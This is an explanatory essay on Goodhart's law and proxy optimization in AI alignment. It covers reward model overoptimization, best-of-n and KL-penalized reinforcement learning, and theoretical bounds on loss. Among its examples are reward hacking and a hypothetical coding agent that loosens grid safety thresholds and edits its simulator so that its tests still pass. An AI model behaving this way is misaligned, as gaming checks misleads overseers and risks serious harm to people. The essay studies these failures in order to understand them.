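# Extremal Goodhart: does stronger optimization of a proxy amount to worst-case selection?

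## Proxies, optimization pressure and the ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 remark about British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and to Marilyn Strathern, who popularized it a year later.

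The short version of Goodhart's law leaves out that trouble starts when the measured quantity stands in for something else that nobody can observe directly. The British authorities cared about economic activity and prices, and the money supply had moved in a fairly stable relation to both. That relation broke when they tried to use the money supply to control them. *Goodhart as epistemologist*, an essay in the newsletter Back of Mind, contrasts this with a thermostat, which also measures and targets one quantity, the temperature of a room. The temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls.

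Machine learning depends heavily on proxies of this kind, and it can optimize them far harder than any central bank could. A proxy that is right about nearly everything will still overrate a few rare options, and a hard enough search may find them. This has led people in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers want, to ask whether strong optimization amounts to worst-case selection. In worst-case selection, the option chosen is the one with the least true value among all those that score well, as if an adversary had picked it.

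### Proxy, goal and error

The proxy, U, is the score that the search optimizes, and the true goal, V, is what the designer wants. The error, X, is the difference U − V, which is positive wherever an option's proxy score exceeds its true value. *New paper*, a 2018 announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writes this as U = V + X.

A dish that looks good usually is good, so looks are a sensible U for a diner choosing between two ordinary burgers. But *Why Agent Foundations?* describes milkshakes and burgers optimized hard for how they look on Instagram, which are pretty, awkward to eat and mediocre in taste. Their U is very high and their V is middling, with X making up the difference.

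In language model training, the proxy is often a reward model. Developers want to optimize for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, but having a person check each response carefully is slow and expensive. So they collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model on them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the reward model learns to predict which of two responses a person will prefer. Its score then serves as U for any number of responses.

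In this case, V could be either the human judgement that the reward model imitates or what people intend. The judgement is more convenient because it can be collected, but Gao and colleagues note a second gap, between the labels people give and what they intend. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it were grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted those labels perfectly would have X = 0 if V were the judgement, but a large X if V were the intent.

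Real reward models often err in mundane ways. *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book (on reinforcement learning from human feedback) lists long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that trigger quirks left over from the reward model's training.

### Two ways of applying pressure

The base distribution is how often each option turns up before any optimization. For a language model, it is the spread of answers the model gives before training on the reward. Optimization pressure is how far selection moves the outcome away from that base distribution.

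The simplest way to apply optimization pressure is best-of-n, which draws n answers from the base distribution, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest U. The language model does not change. There is no pressure when n = 1, and the pressure increases with n.

KL divergence measures optimization pressure. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after optimization to its probability before, averaged over the answers the optimized process gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) describes the special case of a process that keeps drawing answers until one falls in a chosen set. If that set made up 1% of the base output, every answer in it becomes 100 times as likely, and the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

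For best-of-n the formula is

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

Each answer has a percentile u by proxy score, running from 0 to 1. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's percentile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, while the base has a flat density of 1. The KL is the winner's average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which is log n plus (n−1) times the winner's average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL is log n − (n−1)/n. Ten draws give 1.4 nats, 100 give 3.6, 1,000 give 5.9 and 10,000 give 8.2. Each tenfold increase in draws adds only about 2.3 nats, so raising the KL further soon takes a very large number of draws.

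*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which much of the literature has treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The bound is close to the true KL when each answer is so unlikely that the same one rarely comes up twice among the n draws. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the better output's probability, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets. The formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. Long free-form answers usually meet the condition, but for a model that answers yes or no, the formula badly overstates the optimization pressure.

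The other common method, reinforcement learning, changes the model itself. The model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The next round starts from the adjusted model, so the distance from the base can grow well beyond what sampling can practically reach. Designers often restrain this process by maximizing the expected score minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the base. As Beirami and colleagues set out, this objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's base probability is multiplied by exp(U/β) and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. A small β therefore means strong pressure. At β = 0.1, one extra point of score makes an answer about 22,000 times as likely relative to other answers.

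OpenAI reported in 2022 that, on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. Best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach the same divergence.

KL divergence, measured in nats, works well for comparing levels of optimization within one method, but poorly for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without improving either score, while a small change can alter behaviour a great deal and add almost no KL. In their experiments, reinforcement learning increased KL far more than best-of-n for the same effect.

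### Four ways a proxy fails

Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four distinct mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) divided them further. Most of the argument about strong optimization concerns the regressional and extremal mechanisms.

**Regressional Goodhart** occurs when the proxy U is the goal V plus noise X. An option with a very high U probably has both a high V and a high X, so selecting on U selects for both. Garrabrant's example is basketball. Height is correlated with ability and directly helps, but the best player he could name was only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. The seven-footer would still probably be better than a random man of average height, but less good than his height alone would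 suggest. How much less depends on how much the noise varies relative to the goal.

Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect is unavoidable because any inexact metric diverges from the goal in the tail. Garrabrant also calls it by far the most benign of the four. If it is the only problem, the option with the highest U is still the best choice available. Only the forecast of how good that option will be is wrong, and a second proxy with independent errors can correct it, which is why people who train models set aside data for testing.

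**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when a proxy fails outside the range in which it was checked. Options with extreme scores may differ in kind from the ordinary ones for which the proxy worked. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk, had little feeling in his legs, and would have struggled to play basketball at all. His case is not explained by noise, because the disorder that made him so tall is absent in ordinary tall people and damaged the abilities for which height is a proxy.

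This failure is hard to predict because extreme cases are rare. One Wadlow among many millions of people barely changes the correlation between height and ability. Someone who validates a proxy on ordinary cases can therefore find an excellent fit and still learn almost nothing about the cases that strong optimization will select.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the extremal effect can arise. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that is accurate enough over a limited range, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Selection then picks cases outside that range, where the neglected terms dominate. In the second, a change in regime, the proxy was correct in the region where people studied it, but a different relationship holds elsewhere. For example, wind speed relates to height in one way below the atmospheric boundary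 layer and in another way above it.

Reward models look vulnerable to the first route. Gao and colleagues imagine a training set in which longer answers are always better, so the reward model learns to reward length. Optimization then pushes answers past any length in the training set, to where more words no longer improve them but the score keeps rising. They add that they had seen optimized models give very long answers when people wanted short ones.

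Garrabrant gives a test for telling the regressional and extremal effects apart. If U and V follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve in two dimensions, the extremal effect vanishes and the regressional effect remains. This is because the expected V rises with U along a straight line. The line is shallower than it would be for a perfect proxy, which is the regressional loss, but its slope never changes. If the distribution has a boundary, so that some combinations of U and V cannot occur, the extremal effect can return.

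This test uses a mathematical model. For a real reward model, nobody knows the joint distribution in the far tail, so we can't tell whether the line bends somewhere beyond the data. This matters in practice because it affects how hard to optimize. Garrabrant recommends guarding against extremal failure by settling for a high score short of the highest, but if the error is purely regressional, doing so gives up true value without any benefit.

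**Causal Goodhart** occurs when someone intervenes on a proxy that does not cause the goal. For example, a person who wants to be taller might take up basketball because basketball players are tall. The failure is mainly a hazard of intervention and disappears if one only selects people who already score high on the proxy.

**Adversarial Goodhart** requires a second agent that knows which proxy is in use and makes high scores serve its own goal. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height if they know scouts look at it. Garrabrant notes that extremal failure needs no such agent, though an adversary may exploit it, since a few extreme cases are easier to manipulate than all cases.

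### Is regressional Goodhart an instance of the law?

The main objection to the list is that regressional Goodhart is too general to belong on it. If it means only that people who cannot measure a thing perfectly will not optimize it perfectly, then it was obvious before anyone named it, and it fits neither wording of the law. Height, for example, is as imperfect a measure of basketball ability among the very tall as among ordinary people, so it has not ceased to be a good measure and no regularity has collapsed. The objection has some force against Manheim and Garrabrant in particular, because they define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy.

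A result of Majka and El-Mhamdi gives the category less support than it first seems to. They take a normally distributed goal and error and keep only the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the correlation between proxy and goal among the remaining options shrinks towards zero, in inverse proportion to the threshold. Yet if the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising linearly with the threshold, an outcome they call benign. The correlation shrinks because the remaining scores cluster just above the threshold and differ little from each other, but the slope of the relationship between proxy and goal stays the same.

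So the complaint is largely correct as a point about terminology. Regressional error still belongs in the discussion because it is always present, and an observed shortfall may be regressional, extremal or both.

A lesser complaint is that the adversarial category describes agents, while the other three describe relations between quantities, so the four categories may overlap or miss some cases. Manheim and Garrabrant in effect concede the overlap, since their adversaries do damage through the regressional, extremal and causal mechanisms.

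### Three questions about the true value

For judging strong optimization, the name of the mechanism matters less than what becomes of V. Three questions about V often run together:

1. Does the true value fall short of the score?
2. Does it fall in absolute terms as pressure rises?
3. Does it reach the worst available, meaning the lowest true value among the options that score well?

For the random seven-footer, the answer is yes only to the first question. He is less able than his height suggests, but probably still better than a man picked without regard to height. For Wadlow, the answer to the second question is also yes, because a scout who insisted on ever taller players would at some point get worse ones.

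Choosing Wadlow is not obviously worst-case selection. A scout who goes by height alone picks him because he is the tallest, without considering ability. A saboteur would search everyone above seven feet for the person least able to play, and would generally pick someone else. Suppose 100 answers tie for the top reward, with true values (V) from −8 to 6 and an average of 1. An optimizer that ignores V picks among them at random, for an expected value of 1, while an adversary picks the −8. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning resemble the scout because they use only the proxy, U. Whether their results are nevertheless as bad as the saboteur's depends on how true value is distributed among the top scorers.

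The technical literature has names for some of these outcomes, but their definitions vary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimizing the proxy is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Harm answers the second question yes but leaves the third open. Majka and El-Mhamdi also use "strong" in their prose to mean that the expected goal decreases, but their formal definition requires the goal to fall to its lowest possible value. A proof of the strong law can therefore establish either a decline or a fall to the minimum, depending on the definition used.

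Selecting on the proxy alone can drive the goal to its minimum, even without an adversary. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where this happens by making the error depend on the goal, so that the largest errors occur where the goal is smallest.

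## The case for treating strong optimization as an adversary

The case for treating strong optimization as an adversary is that it selects options with extreme scores, which may be exactly the ones the proxy scores wrongly. Engineers often judge a system by its typical behaviour, and they can usually accept one bad output in a million if nothing makes that output more likely to come up. A search can make it more likely, so someone who relies on the result needs assurance about every option the search could reach, as a security engineer does against an attacker, and not just evidence of good behaviour on average.

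The argument is about how much of an adversary's damage a search can do when it selects only for a high proxy score, U, without using the true goal, V. The optimizer doesn't have to be designed to cause harm.

### Search makes rare things common

Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) makes the argument with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A number picked at random from a large collection of these exceeds 4 with a probability of about 0.003%. (The post gives 0.006%, which is the probability of being more than 4 away from zero in either direction.) If you instead pick the largest of 100,000 draws, it exceeds 4 about 96% of the time, and with a million draws it practically always does.

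In a second example, a tiny change in the objective reverses the result of a strong search. The numbers now fall uniformly between 0 and 1, and the search picks the one furthest from 0.499. The top end of the range is only 0.002 further from 0.499 than the bottom end is. The winner comes from the top end about 51% of the time with 10 draws, about 93% of the time with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000. If the search instead picks the number furthest from 0.501, the same percentages apply to the bottom end. By the same logic, two reward models that agree on nearly every answer could lead a weak search to similar answers and a strong search to opposite ones.

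Garrabrant concludes that strong optimization calls for a higher standard of evidence. Roughly, he writes that a scientist is good at telling a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, and a mathematician is good at telling 99.99% from 100%. The mathematician's skill rarely matters when nobody is searching for the exceptions, but it can decide the outcome under strong optimization, because the winning option may lie in the remaining 0.01%. He wants people to understand AI systems as thoroughly as engineers understand steam engines and rockets, though he does not ask for certainty that a system will be safe, which he calls an impossibly high standard.

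The post opens with a puzzle about the number 82,000, which contains only 0s and 1s when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. Nobody has proved that no number above 1 does the same in every base from 2 to 6, but a rough probability estimate makes such a number extremely unlikely. One reader thought the puzzle made the opposite point, because if the number doesn't exist, building a superintelligence won't create it. This is a fair limit on the argument, since search can raise a small probability of finding something but not a probability of zero. With a learned proxy, however, testing can rarely show whether bad, high-scoring options are absent or only rare.

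Garrabrant also says that he is not talking only about adversarial optimization. He thinks any optimization "messes with small probabilities and errors drastically". So "adversary" here describes how carefully a designer has to check the proxy, not what the optimizer is trying to do.

### How far selection can multiply a cost

Best-of-n can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of n. An answer can win only if it appears among the n draws, and if its base probability is p, the chance that it appears at least once is at most n·p.

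Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability, assuming that no two answers tie. Let F be the base probability of drawing an answer that scores no higher than the one in question, counting that answer itself. Best-of-n returns the answer with probability

Fⁿ − (F − p)ⁿ.

For the top-scoring answer, F = 1 and the probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is close to n·p when n·p is small, so a rare top scorer gets almost the full n-fold increase. At n = 10, a rare answer with a median score becomes about fifty times less likely than before.

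*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) supports the same ceiling in another way. It bounds the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes KL divergence. At one end of the family, the measure depends only on the answer whose probability has grown by the largest factor, and the bound tends to log n. The usual formula puts the KL divergence of best-of-n less than one nat below log n. When the formula is accurate, the typical winner's probability has therefore grown by almost the largest factor possible.

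Suppose each answer does some nonnegative amount of harm, with an average of c over the base distribution. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the average harm after selection is at most n·c. For example, if one answer in a million is dangerous, best-of-1,000 could return a dangerous answer up to one time in a thousand.

The derivation doesn't use the score, so the ceiling holds however one of the n draws is picked, even if a saboteur picks the most costly one. Best-of-n comes close to the ceiling when the costly answers are rare and have the highest scores, as they would if an adversary designed the proxy. Strong optimization most clearly deserves the same caution as an attack when the designer knows only the average cost and not which answers are costly, because the designer then can't guarantee a lower ceiling for best-of-n than for the saboteur.

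The ceiling is still a worst case, and the actual average cost may be far below it. If cost is independent of the score, the average cost stays at c however large n gets. If high-cost answers score badly, selection filters them out.

A result by Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, applies similar reasoning to the error of a reward model. They bound the regret of best-of-n, meaning how far its expected true value falls short of what a good comparison policy would achieve. One term in their bound shrinks as n grows, because more draws make it more likely that a good answer is among them. The other term is

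√(n·ε²),

where ε² is the proxy's mean squared error over the base distribution. This term keeps growing with n. To see where it comes from, treat the squared error as the cost. Selection can raise its average to at most n·ε², and the average size of an error is never more than the square root of the average squared error.

Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that an excellent reward model has a typical error of 0.01. Ignoring constant factors, the error term is 0.1 at n = 100. At n = 10,000 it is 1, the full width of the scale, so the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that the regret can be this large, up to logarithmic factors, by constructing cases in which the errors are concentrated on answers that the base model rarely gives. They also say that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, so the bound may be too pessimistic in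 practice. But they point out that it may be impossible to know at what n the harm begins, especially for an individual prompt, which would make it hard for a designer to stop in time.

Other methods can go beyond the n-fold ceiling. Reinforcement learning can in principle make a single answer certain, which multiplies its probability by 1/p. In the extreme case, a search compares every option and takes the one with the highest U, and then the base frequencies don't matter at all. What limits the loss is the largest error on any option, which we can call s. Let a be the option that the search picks and b the option with the highest true value. Then:

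- V(a) is at least U(a) − s, because the proxy overrates a by at most s.
- U(a) is at least U(b), because the search picked a.
- U(b) is at least V(b) − s, because the proxy underrates b by at most s.

Putting these together gives V(a) ≥ V(b) − 2s. If a proxy is never wrong by more than 3 points on a 100-point scale, full optimization loses at most 6 points. Neither a low average error nor a high correlation guarantees a good result under full optimization. Suppose a proxy is exactly right about a billion options, the best of which is worth 90 points, but overrates one worthless option by 95. Its average error is close to zero, but a full search picks the worthless option and loses all 90 points.

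### A rare exploit, worked through

A numerical example shows how a search can go from helpful to harmful. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 outputs are ordinary, with true value V and error X that are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining one is an exploit with a score of U = 10 and a true value of V = −10. The scores of ordinary outputs have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so they practically never reach 10, and the search selects an exploit whenever it samples one.

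The table compares best-of-n with a saboteur who sees the same n draws and hands over the one with the lowest V.

| Draws (n) | Chance that the exploit wins on score | Mean V when the highest score wins | Mean V when a saboteur picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.7 | −3.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −5.5 | −7.5 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −10.0 | −10.0 |

The search helps at first, raising mean V from about zero to a peak near 1.1 at around 25 to 30 draws. Mean V then declines, falling below zero at about 175 draws and reaching −5.5 by 1,000. With 10 draws, the search raises V while the saboteur lowers it, but with 10,000 draws they nearly always return the same output.

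Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the problem. The correlation between U and V across all outputs is about 0.59, which looks respectable for a proxy. Someone who tested 500 outputs would have a 61% chance of seeing no exploit, and would then measure a correlation of about 0.71. Both figures describe the base distribution accurately, but they are of little use for predicting what best-of-1,000 will return.

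The example depends on how far the exploit's score is above the others. If the exploit scored 3 instead of 10, about one ordinary output in 59 would beat it. Its chance of being selected would peak at about 2%, near n = 60, then fall towards zero, because a larger sample nearly always contains an ordinary output with a better score. Strong optimization reliably selects an exploit only if its score exceeds what ordinary outputs can reach at the same level of search, so the argument depends on how heavy the tail of the error is.

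### A boundary on what is possible

Strong search can reverse its effect on V even when there are no exploits. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes a normal distribution in which U and V are correlated, truncated to a ball around the origin. The ball represents a limit on feasibility that does not depend on the correlation.

If the correlation is 0.8 and the radius is 5, every option satisfies U² + V² ≤ 25. Without this limit, options with score U would have an average true value of 0.8U, and more selection would always help. The line V = 0.8U meets the edge of the ball at about U = 3.9. Above that score, no option can have a true value as high as 0.8U.

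Because actual options scatter around the line, the edge starts to affect average V slightly earlier. The average V for a given score peaks at about 2.7, near U = 3.7, a score that roughly one draw in 20,000 exceeds. It then falls to about 2.0 at U = 4.5 and 0.9 at U = 4.9. As U approaches 5, the ball narrows to a single point, where V is 0.

Two features of this example count against treating the search as an adversary. First, the decline is very slow, since it takes more than a hundred million draws to find a score above 4.5. Second, V ends at 0, its average in the base distribution, so extreme optimization for U loses everything gained from the correlation but does not reach the worst case. A saboteur would choose an option in the ball with V as low as −5.

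### Goals that draw on the same resources

In the ball, the points with the highest scores cannot also have a high true value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a more familiar version of this problem, in which a proxy leaves out some of the things people want and all of those things compete for the same resources.

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A resource constraint limits how much of everything there can be at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that mentions only some of the attributes. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

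The paper's example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four attributes to sum to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, since well-being is extremely hard to measure.

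Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises, because a balanced mix is worth more, and it reaches 20 when all four are at 5. The system continues because the proxy can still go higher. It stops when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than the starting total.

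Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

The size of the loss depends on how low the missing attribute can fall. In the example, the designers lose about 2 points out of 16, which is not catastrophic. The paper's main theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. Under this theorem, utility eventually drops below any given level if a missing attribute can fall low enough and if the constraint and the person's preferences satisfy a condition called compactness. Loosely, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns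 tend to produce this, because each extra unit of revenue is worth less, while each lost unit of well-being hurts at least as much as the one before. If two attributes always traded one for one and people valued them equally, the robot could exchange one for the other forever without changing the total, and the theorem would not apply.

This result is strong within the model because it holds for any proxy of this kind and any method of optimization, however benign. Its relevance to actual systems is less certain. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records concerns about how well the results apply to current real-world settings and about conditions that are not very transparent. The model also assumes that the proxy entirely omits some of what people want, whereas a reward model trained on human judgements responds, even if imperfectly, to anything the judges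 notice. The theorem fits best where the judges cannot observe something, such as the long-term effect of an answer on the person who reads it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that behaves much more like an adversary. It improves the proxy by raising one of its attributes a tiny amount, while destroying an enormous amount of an attribute outside it. Whatever the proxy, the person can avoid a loss only by switching this robot off immediately. They find this case unsatisfying and replace it with what they call an efficient robot, which never wastes resources and reduces an attribute outside the proxy only when that helps the proxy. A person can gain from an efficient robot by putting the attributes that currently matter most into the proxy, then updating the proxy or stopping the robot before the balance shifts too far.

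### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a proxy would need to contain a prohibitive amount of information for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely. If so, designers could not practically make the proxy safe by adding what it leaves out.

They consider objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. In one example, a coding agent runs the software of an energy grid, and its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, which creates a serious risk of a large blackout. The designers could forbid any trick they knew about, but there are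 too many to list in advance.

Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case that shows how the argument works.

1. Each outcome is safe with some small probability, independently of all the others. Safe outcomes are worth 1 and unsafe ones 0.
2. The outcomes fall at random into L groups. The environment opens one of the groups at random, and the agent can reach only the outcomes in that group. Any given outcome is therefore attainable with probability 1/L.
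3. The designer has to fix the proxy before knowing which group will open. The agent finds out which group it is and picks the outcome in it with the highest proxy score.
4. For the agent to do well on average, the highest-scoring outcome has to be safe in a good share of the L groups. A proxy that contained no information about safety would get this right only at the low base rate.
5. Doing better in a group takes information about that group. The minimum is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads as often as the designer wants a safe result and a coin that lands heads at the base rate.
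6. Information about one group reveals nothing about another, so the requirement adds up over all L groups. Concentrating on a few groups doesn't reduce the total.

The general theorem has the same form:

information needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × KL(threshold, baseline).

Attainability is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried. The threshold is the true value below which an outcome counts as catastrophic. The baseline is the expected true value from maximizing the best objective that contains no information about what the designer wants, plus half its standard deviation. The KL term again compares two coins, whose chances of heads are the threshold and the baseline.

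With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the KL term is about 1.6 nats, or 2.3 bits, and the formula gives a proxy of about 2.3 million bits. That is under 300 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. This size is not prohibitive, so the conclusion depends on much more extreme values.

Marklund and colleagues have more extreme values in mind. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy would need to cover perhaps millions or billions of them. But the KL term grows only logarithmically as the baseline shrinks. Lowering the baseline from 0.01 to one in a million raises the term from 2.3 bits to 9, and a baseline of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ raises it to about 165. For the term to reach a terabyte, the baseline would have to be about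 1 in 2^(16 trillion).

A baseline that small can make sense if outcomes are long records of data, because nearly every possible record is meaningless noise. But a designer can rule out noise with very little information. The theorem doesn't account for this because it assumes that the true values of outcomes are independent of one another, so an agent that learns one noisy record is worthless learns nothing about the next. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because people and reward models both generalize from one case to similar ones, although reward models do it unreliably.

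Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes form clusters that share the same value. The result then depends on how often the agent can reach a cluster, rather than a particular outcome. They argue that this may not help much, because if all the outcomes in a cluster are equally attainable in a given environment, reaching the cluster is no easier than reaching a single member. But that seems doubtful for broad clusters. For example, one cluster might contain all the futures in which the grid runs normally and nobody has tampered with the safety thresholds. An environment where a storm hits on a certain day might rule out one of these futures but still allow countless others. A capable agent could nearly always reach some member of the cluster, so the attainability would be close to 1. With the same threshold and baseline, the minimum would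 drop to 2.3 bits.

The calculation shows that the theorem requires a prohibitive amount of information in the proxy only where values fail to generalize across outcomes that the agent can readily reach. It doesn't show that a small proxy would be safe, because the theorem gives only a minimum, and a designer could supply many megabytes of information about the wrong things. Marklund and colleagues also prove that suitably limited optimization of a poor proxy can improve on the starting point, so even in their model the danger comes from strong optimization.

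### Indifferent and hostile selection

Changing the true values while keeping the scores the same can distinguish an indifferent search from a hostile one. In the worked example, suppose the rare output still scores 10 but has a true value of +10 instead of −10. Best-of-10,000 picks it as often as before, and the mean V is now 10. A saboteur would instead look for the worst ordinary output, which would have a V of about −3.9.

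By this test, all of the results above concern indifferent optimizers, except the ceilings, which hold for any selection rule, and the wasteful robot, which represents the worst case among all robots that raise the proxy. Marklund and colleagues also draw this distinction, noting that an agent maximizing the exact opposite of the true reward would typically do far worse than one maximizing an arbitrary objective. The catastrophes they consider are no worse than those the arbitrary objective would produce. Strong optimization of a flawed proxy can therefore be disastrous without being worst-case selection.

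Indifferent and hostile selection can still produce the same outcome. The simplest case is when all the options at the top of the proxy's ranking are about equally bad, as at n = 10,000 in the worked example. A saboteur who has to choose from those options can't pick anything much worse than the search would. Competition for resources can have the same effect. If lowering an attribute missing from the proxy always frees something that raises the proxy, a robot that optimizes only the proxy will drive that attribute to its minimum, just as a robot designed to minimize it would.

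Strong optimization and worst-case selection can also coincide in adversarial Goodhart. If someone hostile writes candidate answers to suit the proxy, best-of-n will pick them only because they score highest. The terms "attack" and "defence" are literally correct in this case because a hostile person is involved.

Where none of these conditions holds, an indifferent search, like the scout who goes by height alone, does only as badly as the average top scorer. A worst-case analysis is still valid as a guarantee, but too pessimistic as a forecast. The same caution applies to builder-breaker analysis, a way of testing alignment proposals in which one person suggests a training method and another looks for any harmful model it might produce.

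The distinction also affects which defences work. Suppose the designer of the worked example adds a filter that catches 99% of exploits, regardless of their scores. Exploits now make up about one output in 100,000. At n = 1,000, the chance of picking one falls from 63% to 1%, and mean V rises from −5.5 to about 2.2. The search would need about a hundred times as many draws to bring the chance back to 63%. The same filter gives no protection against an attacker who knows which exploits get through and can submit any output.

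## The case that error costs a discount and no more

Searching harder can still help when a noisy proxy overstates the true value of what the search finds. If the error is ordinary noise, unrelated to the true goal, each extra point of proxy score raises the expected true value by a fixed fraction of a point, so a harder search always gives a better expected result.

### A constant fraction of the score

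Suppose that true value V and error X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0, and that U = V + X. Define

k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Now split V into two parts, kU and a remainder V − kU. The covariance of the remainder with U is Var(V) − k(Var(V) + Var(X)), and the choice of k makes this zero. When variables are jointly normal, zero covariance implies independence, so the remainder averages 0 at every score. Therefore

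E[V | U] = kU.

The same fraction, k, applies after any selection that uses only the score, including best-of-n and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The expected true gain is k times the proxy gain, however strong the optimization is. Gao and colleagues use this formula to interpret their experiments with reward models.

With equal variances, k is one half. The table shows the results of best-of-n when both variances are 1, as in the worked example of a rare exploit but without the exploits. The table uses the mean of the largest of n standard normal draws, which *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* approximates as (0.2069·ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

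| Draws (n) | Mean score of the winner | Mean V of the winner | Mean V of the truly best draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The gap between score and true value triples from the first row to the last, and so does the true value. A growing gap alone therefore doesn't show that the proxy is breaking down.

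The loss looks smaller in the last column, which shows that at every n the winner has about 71% of the true value that a perfect proxy would have found. That fraction is the correlation between U and V, and k is its square. With a correlation of 0.9, the gain in true value is therefore 81% of the gain in proxy score and 90% of the gain that a perfect proxy would have produced.

Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the formula to normal errors that are correlated with the goal. If c is the covariance of V and X, the fraction becomes

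(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c).

With variances of 2 for V and 1 for X, the fraction is 2/3 when c = 0 and 3/5 when c = 1. At c = −1 it is exactly 1, so the score is right on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V varies more than X, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. With variances of 1 for V and 4 for X, and c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers true value by a quarter of a point on average. But then U and V are negatively correlated across the whole base distribution, which an ordinary test would show. As long as V and X are jointly normal, a proxy that works on typical options also works on extreme ones.

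### The top scorer is rarely the best option

Even when two quantities are strongly correlated, the highest value of one seldom goes with the highest value of the other. Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2015) explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which matter equally, are independent and are normally distributed. In this model, smarter people are always richer on average, with no hidden trade-off at the extremes, but we should still expect the richest person to be someone other than the smartest.

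Among about 32,000 people, one would be more than 4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, and about 43 would be more than 3 above it. The smartest person probably has ordinary conscientiousness, so their two scores add up to a little over 4. The most conscientious of the 43 is likely to be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean on that trait, which brings their total to more than 5.

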